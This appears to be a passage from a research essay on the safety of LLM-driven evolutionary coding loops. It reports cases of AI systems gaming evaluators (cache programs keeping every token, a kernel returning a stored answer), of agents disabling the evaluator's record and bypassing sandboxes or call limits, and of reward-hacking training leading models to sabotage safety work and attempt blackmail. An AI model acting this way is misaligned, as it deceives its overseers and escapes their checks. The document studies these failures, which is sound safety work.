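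Run length matters for the same reason. Runs whose best lineages have four to six steps can't show what selection achieves over 15. But longer runs don't always help. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three loops 40 times each for 200 iterations on five tasks, and calculated how best to divide a given budget between more runs and longer runs. With a tenth of the full budget on a task about scheduling requests to language models, a loop called EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, whereas OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

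The ranking of the loops can also change with the budget. On a task about sending data to many places cheaply, EvoX had the worst expected result of the three loops with one run and the best with 40. On circle packing, OpenEvolve's expected score rose from 2.547 with one run to 2.623 with the best of 40. Comparisons at a single budget, such as $20 per problem, are therefore weak evidence about which loop is better in general. Gideoni and colleagues think their conclusion probably holds at much larger budgets. They cite later work in which a very simple loop competed with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Nobody outside Google has repeated the comparison with AlphaEvolve's full budget on the kissing number, where AlphaEvolve's lead was largest.

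### Which part a safety argument must cover

When selection contributes little, the loop applies less optimization pressure. Suppose a winning program has six steps in its lineage, and 100 candidates were split equally among them, so that each step kept the best of about 17. By the best-of-n formula, selection then adds at most about 16 bits, compared with 78 bits in the earlier example with 15 steps. Programs have less opportunity to drift over many generations toward something the model would hardly ever write on its own, so a reviewer can treat the result more like an unusually good answer from the language model.

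But this also weakens the case for calling the loop a safe tool. That case relied on a human-written objective and a controller with fixed rules, both of which act through selection. If the language model does most of the search, they control less of what the loop does. A developer who has tested a loop with one generator would have to test it again with a new one, even if the evaluator and the controller stayed the same.

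Selection is weak in both of the simple methods, but they still keep the highest-scoring program at the end. Taking the best of 1,000 independent samples amounts to about 8.5 bits of selection. If one program in a thousand exploits a flaw in the evaluator, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 samples does, and that program is selected if the flaw gives it the top score. Sequential conditioned sampling also puts earlier programs and their scores into the prompt, so the language model can imitate the better ones even though the controller chose the programs at random. The model then does some of the selection, which counting samples doesn't measure.

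The language model's share has probably grown since FunSearch, which needed about a thousand times as many samples as AlphaEvolve. Stronger language models will probably need less selection on problems that their training covers well. For such problems, independent sampling may be safer, because each program is a single answer to a prompt that people can read and doesn't descend from earlier programs. The evolutionary loop is most useful on problems where the evaluator supplies information that the model lacks, but errors in the evaluator can also influence the programs most on those problems.

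## What happens when the evaluator can be exploited?

A program exploits its evaluator when it scores well through a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward hacking. Freezing the generator's weights doesn't prevent it, because the controller favors whatever scores well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes such exploits as frequent in AlphaEvolve experiments. One user reported that the system had defined a new type of list in which "length" meant something different.

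### Four exploited evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical experiments. Some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, must hold at infinitely many points, but an evaluator can check only a finite number. Suppose it checks 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function cos(20πx) − 0.5 equals 0.5 at all of these points but drops to −1.5 halfway between them. If negative values help the score, selection will favor functions that are negative only in the gaps.

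Another of their problems asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration from a finite number of sample values. The loop always found a highly irregular function that exploited this estimate and scored above 0.411, which mathematicians had already proved the true value can't exceed. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now accept only step functions with steps of a fixed size, which can't have such irregularities.

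The second case comes from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). While a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. To save memory, a program can choose which results to keep and discard the rest. The researchers evolved such programs with OpenEvolve and scored each by how well the model then did on tasks with long texts. Two of the evolved programs scored 95.6 with 88% of the cache supposedly discarded, compared with 95.7 for the full cache.

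The programs were meant to call a standard function that puts the k most important token positions last, and then return only those k. In both winning programs, the language model had deleted the five characters of code that cut off the rest, so the programs returned every position. The evaluator didn't count the positions returned. After the researchers restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

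*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes a similar gap in a load-balancing task. Some large language models contain many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The program had to spread the experts over several processors. Its score combined its speed with its balance, measured as the average load per processor divided by the highest load (1 is perfect). One candidate achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, presumably because that left very little to balance. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

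In the fourth case, the exploit affected publicly announced results. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary loop that wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the standard code. The evaluator had left the correct answer in memory, and the kernel could return it without doing the calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged that the loop had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and revised its claims.

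A generator can produce these exploits without intending to cheat. Deleting five characters is an ordinary programming mistake, and selection made it the winning strategy. The redefined list looks more deliberate, but the score doesn't show whether it was. Evaluator exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a loop contains an agent. But the Sakana AI case counts somewhat against Karnofsky's expectation that a tool won't mislead its users, because the kernel misled its developers even though no part of the loop needed any information about them.

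### How one inflated score spreads through the archive

An evolutionary coding loop can build new programs from an exploit, whereas in independent sampling the exploit is just one bad program among many. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports circle-packing runs with OpenEvolve's official settings, under which an exploit can spread quickly. The archive is split into five populations, called islands, of up to five programs each. In 70% of draws, the controller takes the parent from the top 20% of an island, which is one program when the island holds five. An exploit with the highest score therefore becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new candidates. A program that doesn't exploit the evaluator usually can't reach that score, so usually only another exploit can replace it. After every 50 candidates,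 the controller copies the best programs to neighboring islands, so the exploit can reach all five within a few rounds of copying.

Oved, Pony and colleagues audited 600 runs on five tasks and found this pattern (*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, 2026). In one task, a program must order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. One evolved program scheduled only 3 of them and scored about five times as high as the best independent samples. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the same score.

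The table shows how often the best program of a run failed a direct check of whether it had done its job.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
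| Circle packing | No flaw found | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | No flaw found | 0 of 120 |

Most of these rates are low, but people usually run a loop several times and keep the best result. If an exploit wins 2.5% of runs, as in transaction scheduling, there is a 64% chance that it wins at least one of 40, and that run will have the highest score. Exploits can also distort research on the loops themselves. In transaction scheduling, one loop seemed to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but this fell to 1.02 after the researchers removed the exploits.

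An exploit can also displace real discoveries. In a later run by Poudel and colleagues, the best program at iteration 1,073 scored about 90.7 without exploiting the evaluator, close to the best policy the whole project produced. At iteration 1,264, it was replaced by a program that scored about 95.6 through the exploit of keeping every token. The search didn't retain the earlier program, so the researchers had to go back to iteration 1,073 for their result.

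### Defenses and the evidence for them

The simplest defense is to check the output as well as the score. Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator count the returned tokens and reject any program that returned the wrong number. The evaluators for circle packing and for points in a triangle already validated their outputs, and Oved and colleagues found no exploits there. But such checks catch only the exploits that somebody has anticipated. Google's researchers listed common exploitation patterns in a prompt for a language model that reviewed each AlphaEvolve experiment before it started. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, this review caught many problems, but new exploits still commonly appeared during runs.

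Another defense is to limit what the generator can edit. Cheng and colleagues found more and subtler exploits when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only small edits. In one task, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another, a rewritten program cut its costs by 90% by leaving out part of the data it was supposed to send. The researchers compare small edits to the penalties in reinforcement learning that keep a model close to its earlier version.

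Restricting edits to one part of a program protects the rest only if the controller enforces the restriction. OpenEvolve lets users mark the part that may change, and Poudel and colleagues assumed the rest was locked. The exploit at iteration 1,264 changed code outside the marked part. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and its editing routine didn't reject changes outside them.

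Held-out tests, which the search never uses, help catch programs that only fit particular test cases. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a loop that evolved the software around a language model to make it write secure code. One variant scored a perfect 100 on the 30 tasks used in the search, compared with 46.7 for the original, but the result was an artifact. In other runs, which used the Darwin Gödel Machine, a loop whose agent rewrites its own code, the winning programs had hardcoded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. Google researchers had a milder version of this problem when they used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports unintended reward hacking and smaller gains on test data than the search had suggested.

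But held-out tests don't reveal a flaw that all the tests share. The search used only a fraction of the benchmark, yet the cache programs scored 95.6 on the full benchmark because keeping every token works on any text. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried held-out tests on coding agents that could read and edit the visible tests for 154 programming problems. They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. Three solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, including the hidden ones, with shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general. A few legitimate solutions failed a hidden test.

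Language models that judged the solutions did better. The best two made no mistakes on the problems with clear specifications, although there were only 12 true cases of hacking or shortcuts to find. These judges looked at finished solutions that nobody had selected for fooling them. A loop that uses a judge's verdicts to choose parents also selects programs that the judge wrongly approves.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Samvelyan and colleagues evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found strange prompts that also caused the second model to rate safe answers as unsafe. A judge that compared answers with each other, instead of scoring them one at a time, was harder to exploit.

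Vesper, a loop built by Ishibashi and colleagues, uses a coding agent to generate candidates and a second agent to review them. After the evaluator scores a candidate, the reviewer reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Candidates flagged as exploits can't become parents. On circle packing, the reviewer flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of candidates in two settings with the stronger generator, GPT-5.2-Codex, and none with the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

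Without a reviewer, the stronger generator produced circle-packing programs that scored above 10 billion, even though the sum of the radii can't exceed 2.877. Even circle packing can therefore be exploited if the evaluator is unsound.

The researchers conclude that review improves the search when the generator is strong, but their best scores don't support this. When they ignored all scores above 3, the runs without a reviewer reached 2.63599 in both settings. The runs with a reviewer reached 2.63599 in one setting and 2.63110 in the other. The runs with a reviewer tested about a quarter fewer candidates, because the reviewer used part of the budget. With only two runs per setting, small differences are weak evidence. A reviewer should be more useful when exploits have plausible scores, since a score threshold can't catch those.

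Vesper's results fit Bostrom's prediction that stronger generators find more unintended solutions, but other evidence is less clear. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less than its weaker ones, though they caution that stronger models may have less need to cheat on a fixed set of problems. Specification quality mattered a great deal in their experiments. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded test answers on 0.7% of the clear problems, but on 4 of the 9 problems where the tests rejected some correct solutions.

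### Hacking that changes the model

In reinforcement learning, an exploit can change the model that finds it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, either through training documents or in its instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where these methods worked. One method ended the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. Another returned an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, and a third changed how the testing software reported failures.

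The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in situations unrelated to programming tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the broader misalignment mostly didn't appear.

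*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct solution would fail, and the instructions included hints about possible hacks. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time.

The researchers then measured misalignment in other situations. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never did. Models trained on a repaired version of the same tasks also scored low on misalignment. Telling the model that hacking was acceptable prevented the rise here too, although Jose and Stastny mention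 another replication that found no measurable benefit.

A standard coding loop can't produce this effect, because its generator's weights are frozen and people can delete an archive full of exploits. But the generator may have learned to hack before the run began. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). This is one pair of models on one benchmark, but a user who switches to a generator trained with more reinforcement learning may see more exploits of the same evaluator.

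A model can also learn exploits later, if developers train it on an archive that contains them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that a model could learn reward hacking when only 1% of its training examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning amplified the behavior. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, a training set made from the 69 best programs would have consisted entirely of exploits.

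### Frozen models can pick up exploits from their prompts

A model's behavior depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and a coding loop fills the prompt with earlier outputs and their scores. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) showed that such feedback alone can cause reward hacking. In one experiment, a language model with fixed weights wrote social media posts to maximize engagement and saw its earlier posts each time. Over several rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic.

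Newer models still have this weakness. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from programming tests, some of which were wrong. A model with a correct program should have kept it, but even the latest models often followed the wrong tests instead.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested a setup closer to a coding loop. They used reinforcement learning to produce small models that cheated on programming tests, then gave these models' programs to unmodified models as references for new tasks. The table shows the share of new programs with a confirmed hack when the references came from a model that usually tampered with the test reports.

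| Model that saw the references | 3 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Some of these models copied the hack most of the time and others almost never, so the choice of generator matters a lot. The form of the hack mattered too. When the references usually ended the test program early, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the hack less than 20% of the time, perhaps because that code looked less like a normal part of a project.

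Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of unmodified models, each using the previous model's programs as references. On hard tasks, some chains kept producing hacks long after the original cheating model had left. In one group of chains, justifications for the hack appeared in the programs more often and became more persuasive. This weakens the argument that people can check evolved programs by reading them, because a well-explained hack may convince a reviewer. Review by a language model let fewer hacks through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

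An evolutionary coding loop can therefore spread an exploit in two ways. The controller selects a program containing the exploit as a parent because of its score, and the generator may imitate that program because it appears in the prompt. Deleting the affected programs stops both, but someone has to recognize them first. If the evaluator keeps its flaw, the next run may find the exploit again. Poudel and colleagues saw the same five characters disappear in two runs, and again in a third that started from a different program.

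### What carries over from reinforcement learning

A search that optimizes a flawed score tends to find the flaw if it can reach it, and this general finding applies to coding loops too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares exploitation through weights, selection and prompts, and shows that KL divergence and similar distances can't establish which method is most vulnerable, because vulnerability also depends on where the flaw is. For example, 6,000 independent samples will almost certainly miss an exploit that the model writes once in a billion programs, but reinforcement learning or a long lineage could still reach it through intermediate programs that each score a little higher.

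The evidence that hacking makes a model more broadly misaligned doesn't apply to the loop itself, because the misalignment in those experiments came from changes to the weights, which the loop doesn't make. The evidence still matters when choosing a generator, since the developer may have trained the model on tasks that could be hacked in similar ways. Before giving the model a real task, a user can measure how often it exploits a deliberately flawed evaluator.

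In a standard loop, the harm from an exploit depends mostly on what people do with the winning program. A cache program that keeps every token wastes memory, and an engineer would probably notice quickly. A scheduler that drops 297 of 300 transactions could lose customers' payments if a company installed it because of its score.

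## Can the evolved programs be optimizers or agents themselves?

A company that installs an evolved scheduler runs the scheduler, not the loop that found it. The scheduler could be dangerous even if the loop was safe, so it needs its own assessment.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analyze what happens when one optimizer finds another. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This definition depends on how the system works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

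Hubinger and colleagues call the process that selects a system the base optimizer. If the selected system also searches, it is an inner optimizer, which they call a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective can differ from the one used to select it. They imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Looking for doors and looking for red things work equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skillfully to the wrong object.

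### When one search produces another

A simple model from the same work shows why this might happen. Suppose a base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization pressure in total, and the program it selects must handle N cases that each need a different solution. Building a program that can do x bits of searching on any one case takes f(x) bits. The base optimizer spreads what is left over the N cases, so the total for each case is

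(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Adding search increases the total as long as each additional bit of search takes fewer than N bits to build. For example, suppose P is 60 and each bit of search takes 2 bits to build. With one case, the total is 60 bits without search and 30 if all 60 go into building search. With ten cases, the total is 6 bits without search and still 30 with it.

In a coding loop, search is much easier to build than this, because the generator can add a standard search routine from a software library in a single edit. The OpenEvolve program for circle packing ended up calling such a routine, even though it had only one case to solve and could have returned a plain list of positions. Selection among programs could hardly have placed the 26 circles as precisely, because it applies far less optimization pressure than that requires.

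Hubinger and colleagues name several conditions that should make inner optimizers more likely. They were thinking mainly of neural networks, so the last column of the table is an extrapolation.

| Condition | Why it favors an inner optimizer | In a coding loop |
|---|---|---|
| Varied cases | A search can adapt to a new case at once | Strong in generalizer mode, where one program must handle every size of input |
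| Pressure for short solutions | A search routine can be shorter than the answers it finds | Present if users also score simplicity |
| People in the task | Predicting people involves reasoning about how they pursue goals | Absent from circle packing |
| A wide range of possible algorithms | More of them are optimizers | Strong, since a program can contain any algorithm |
| A path of small improvements | Training can miss an optimizer that is useless until complete | Hardly needed, since one edit can add a whole routine |
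| Memory | Stored results allow longer computations | Available to any program |
| No penalty for running time | Fast programs have to rely on ready-made rules | Depends on the evaluator's time limit |

They also suggest that narrow tasks should make inner optimizers rarer. This seems less true of evolved code, since inner optimizers appear even in programs evolved for circle packing, which is about as narrow as a task can be. A narrow task does limit what the inner optimizer can search through.

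### Search mode produces optimizers on purpose

AlphaEvolve's search mode makes up for the slowness of language models. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. In search mode, the model writes a search procedure instead of the network itself. Each procedure runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, in which it may try millions of networks, and is scored on the best one it finds. A thousand calls to the model can thus lead to a billion or more attempts.

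A packing program from search mode meets the definition of an optimizer. It searches through arrangements of circles, its code contains the quantity to maximize, and it keeps the arrangements that score better. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "mesa-optimizer" for cases where the task isn't itself to produce an optimizer. In search mode that is the task, so the program falls outside their main concern. The OpenEvolve program comes closer to being a mesa-optimizer, because its task was to return 26 circles and search turned out to be a useful way to do so.

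These inner optimizers look harmless. A packing program's objective is written in its code, whereas researchers would have to work out a neural network's objective from billions of weights. For example, the packing program might maximize the sum of the radii minus a penalty for overlaps, which isn't quite the evaluator's score. Someone who can follow the code can see the difference, and the evaluator rejects any arrangement that breaks the rules.

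The circle-packing program has no model of the outside world and can change only where the circles go. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search methods extend to the real world. In the extreme case, a system understands how its developers select it and behaves well only so that they will select it. The packing program has no information about being selected. It stops when its time is up and passes on only an arrangement of circles.

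The mistake with the red doors can also happen in more practical tasks. Suppose an evolved scheduler searches for the order of jobs that leaves the fewest jobs waiting. If all the test jobs take about the same time, this also keeps the average wait short, and the scheduler scores well. In a data center with a few very long jobs, the scheduler might postpone those jobs indefinitely. That would be a serious fault, but the scheduler could not resist being corrected.

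### Programs that call language models

An evolved program becomes more like an agent when it can call a language model. Researchers call the code that organizes such calls a scaffold. A simple scaffold sends the model the same question five times and returns the most common answer. A more complex one lets the model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) evolved a scaffold that improves other programs. Their starting version asked GPT-4 for several improvements to a program and returned the one with the highest score. They then ran this "improver" on its own code, ran the result on itself, and so on. An improver's score was the average score of the programs it produced on a test task. GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods, including genetic algorithms that used the language model to write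 the mutations. On a logic problem not used in this process, programs from the original improver scored 21.2% and programs from a fourth-round improver scored 75.1%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse on average.

Some of the new improvers also removed restrictions. Zelikman and colleagues had limited the number of calls to the language model but did not strictly enforce the limit at first. Most programs initially kept to it, but those that ignored it scored better, so the process favored them. This fits Bostrom's prediction that a search may end up taking extra resources. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements and looked for code that bypassed the sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. They found such code in 0.42% of the improvements, and in 0.46% when the starting program contained an explicit warning. According to comments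 in the code, the reason was efficiency or something similar. The researchers searched for only two pieces of text, so the rates are rough.

Evolved scaffolds aren't always better than simple ones. Gideoni and colleagues compared three automated methods on competition mathematics, and all three chose scaffolds that did worse on new questions than a majority vote. A scaffold's score can vary considerably between tests, so the methods had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by luck. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly, even independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers.

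### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved complete coding agents that modify their own code. The first agent was a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the controller picks an agent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent analyzes its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version enters the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

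After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. These features also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the modifications, so the evolved agents were probably also better at improving agents.

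Unlike a packing program, these agents choose commands, observe the results and adjust their next steps. Zhang and colleagues ran them in sandboxes with time limits, didn't use them in real software projects, and found no evidence of malicious behavior.

Zhang and colleagues did find an agent that exploited its objective. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop the language model from claiming to have used tools it had never called. One agent disabled part of the record that the evaluator relied on, against its instructions, and reached a perfect score after only two modifications. The false claims continued, but the evaluator no longer detected them. The agents couldn't see the detection code, and such exploits were more frequent when they could.

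The controller of the Darwin Gödel Machine is fixed, so the agents can't change how the archive works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems that relax this restriction, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which even the procedure for making modifications can change. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) evolves an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 without using test scores to guide the process. Loops that evolve agents therefore don't need a fixed controller or a human-written evaluator, both of which support the case for calling a coding loop a tool.

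### Evolved agents can lose their safeguards

Agents can become less safe even if nothing exploits the evaluator. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience and called this kind of unintended decline in safety "misevolution". Several of their experiments left the language model's weights unchanged.

In one experiment, an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. In another, a program search called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving an agent's workflow, the code that determines how the agent calls its language model. AFlow is close to an evolutionary coding loop because it proposes workflows as code and scores them on programming tasks. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software. They also tested simple remedies,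 instructing the first agent to treat its memories only as references and adding a safety instruction to the second agent's workflow.

| Response to harmful requests | Stored strategies | Evolved workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, before evolution | 99.4% | 36.3% |
| Refused, after evolution | 54.4% | 5.6% |
| Refused, with the remedy | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Attack succeeded, before evolution | 0.6% | 54.4% |
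| Attack succeeded, after evolution | 20.6% | 83.1% |
| Attack succeeded, with the remedy | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The evolved workflow looked innocuous. It asked the model for three solutions, then used another call to combine them or choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step could favor a more detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often a more harmful one. Probability may explain much of the drop in refusals. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and its three attempts are independent, it refuses all three only 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% observed. The attempts probably aren't fully independent. Still, no part of the workflow needed a harmful purpose for refusals to drop.

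Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then adopted the rule that refunds lead to good ratings. In a test of agents that made and reused their own software tools, 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average across eight models. That figure doesn't show how much self-improvement added to the risk, because a model that writes a new tool each time may also write insecure code.

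Later studies compare evolving agents with unchanged ones more carefully. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving personal assistant with a copy that couldn't change. In some cases, an update helped with one task but caused a safety failure in a later one, while the unchanged copy stayed safe. The researchers searched for such cases deliberately, so the results don't show how common these failures are. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that save reusable skills. Saving skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 settings, but also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

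These results are further evidence that frozen weights don't guarantee stable behavior. Most of the failures are weaker refusals, insecure code or bad rules of thumb, and none of the results show that evolved agents acquire goals of their own.

### Can a search without goals return a program that has one?

A writer called Veedrac argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) that it can. The argument is a story about a language model that has no goals and no memory, and doesn't plan beyond a single answer:

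1. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online.
2. The user asks for a better way, and the model answers with a short script.
3. The script asks the same model for a list of ideas, asks it for code to carry out each idea, and runs that code.
4. Anyone who runs the script starts a system that pursues paperclips and can act in the world.

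The model can produce an agent without having a hidden goal of becoming one. Its training made it good at finding answers that work, and a program that pursues the user's goal is such an answer. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from strong optimization over a wide range of possible answers, and that agents are a powerful kind of answer that is easy to find.

One commenter objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless, such as a very precise measurement of a piece of wood. The reply was that a number is safe because it can contain so little else, whereas the shortest program that would get the measurement done could be dangerous. Another commenter found the post more like a story than an argument, and doubted that planning and acting can be neatly separated, because a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan.

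A related worry is that a search through all possible programs could return a malign one. Some of those programs contain reasoners with goals. If such a reasoner worked out that something was selecting programs by their outputs, it could produce good outputs until it was chosen, then use its position to pursue its own goals. This argument originally concerned idealized methods that consider every program. Hubinger and colleagues also find it plausible that a search for the shortest program that solves a task would return an optimizer.

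Both arguments are weak for small evolved functions. A few hundred lines of ordinary code are very unlikely to contain a reasoner that understands its own selection. Even today's language models need billions of weights for their knowledge of the world. Extra reasoning would also use up running time. Of all possible programs, a coding loop considers only some thousands that its generator is likely to write. An accidental malign program is therefore improbable, though a generator with bad tendencies could still write one on purpose.

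Small size stops being a safeguard when an evolved program can call a language model, because one line of code then gives it access to everything the model can do. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) evolves coding agents from a seed with a two-sentence prompt, one tool for running commands and an empty memory. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a deliberately minimal hand-written scaffold solves about 74% of SWE-bench tasks, and an automatically evolved one reaches 71.9%. An agent can therefore be very capable with little code around its model.

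Veedrac's user reads the script and decides not to run it. A coding loop lacks this safeguard, because the evaluator runs every candidate. The script would score badly in a sealed test environment, where its calls would fail, but it might score well with a network connection and access to a model.

The evidence so far supports only part of Veedrac's argument. STOP shows that a language model can write useful programs that call language models, but its starting program already called one. AFlow shows that a search for better performance can produce an agent that is less safe. Neither search produced an agent with goals in the outside world from an ordinary task. A more direct test would give a loop an ordinary programming task, make a language model available to the candidate programs without mentioning it, and count how many winning programs used it.

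### What makes an evolved program more like an agent

How dangerous an evolved program is depends mostly on what it can access. A program that can only return numbers is relatively harmless, however well it searches. Access to a language model gives a program general knowledge, and a network connection or the ability to run commands lets it act on that knowledge. Users can block whichever of these they don't need, both in the test environment and when installing the program.

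Program length matters most when the program can't call a model, because everything it can do must then be in its own code. Longer programs have more room for complicated strategies and unnoticed code. Limiting length helps, but it also favors compact search procedures over lists of ready-made answers.

A program that runs longer can search more, and one that also keeps a memory can adapt to what happens around it. These conditions often change after testing. A scheduler may run for ten minutes in a sealed simulator and then for months in a data center, where it controls real machines and its decisions affect the jobs it receives next.

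## What changes when the generator is an agent or learns during the search?

Since late 2025, developers have built systems that drop the fixed controller, the frozen weights or the human-written evaluator, mostly to get better results. Each of those features supported a different part of the argument that the loop is a safe tool.

### Agents that run the search

AVO, short for agentic variation operators, is a method from the chip company Nvidia that hands most of the controller's work to a coding agent. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, write one step of an ordinary loop as

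Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P)),

where P is the archive of programs and their scores. Sample is the fixed rule that draws parents, and Generate is the call to the language model. AVO replaces both with a single agent:

Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f).

Here f is the evaluator, and K is a library of manuals and existing code. A step now works as follows:

1. The agent reads whichever earlier programs it chooses, compares where they lose time, and looks things up in K.
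2. It edits the code and runs the evaluator.
3. If the program is wrong or too slow, the agent looks for the cause and tries again, often many times.
4. It commits a new version. The archive accepts only correct programs that are at least as fast as the best so far.

A separate mechanism detects when the agent is stuck and suggests new directions.

Chen and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 for seven days without human intervention to speed up a kernel for attention, the central calculation in today's language models. The agent explored over 500 ideas and committed 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open kernel. Experts had spent months tuning both. On a wider set of 80 configurations, the agent's kernel still beat Nvidia's library in 68 and FlashAttention-4 in 74, so the agent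 had not simply fitted it to the test cases.

The evaluator stays fixed in AVO, but people can see less of the search. AVO's agent can keep a long plan in its own conversation instead of passing it through the archive, and most of the ideas it abandoned appear only in that conversation. The agent also plans its own work, as Bostrom expected a sophisticated search to do. It therefore rates much higher than the standard loop on long-term planning, which Chan and colleagues associate with agency. It can also run commands on its computer.

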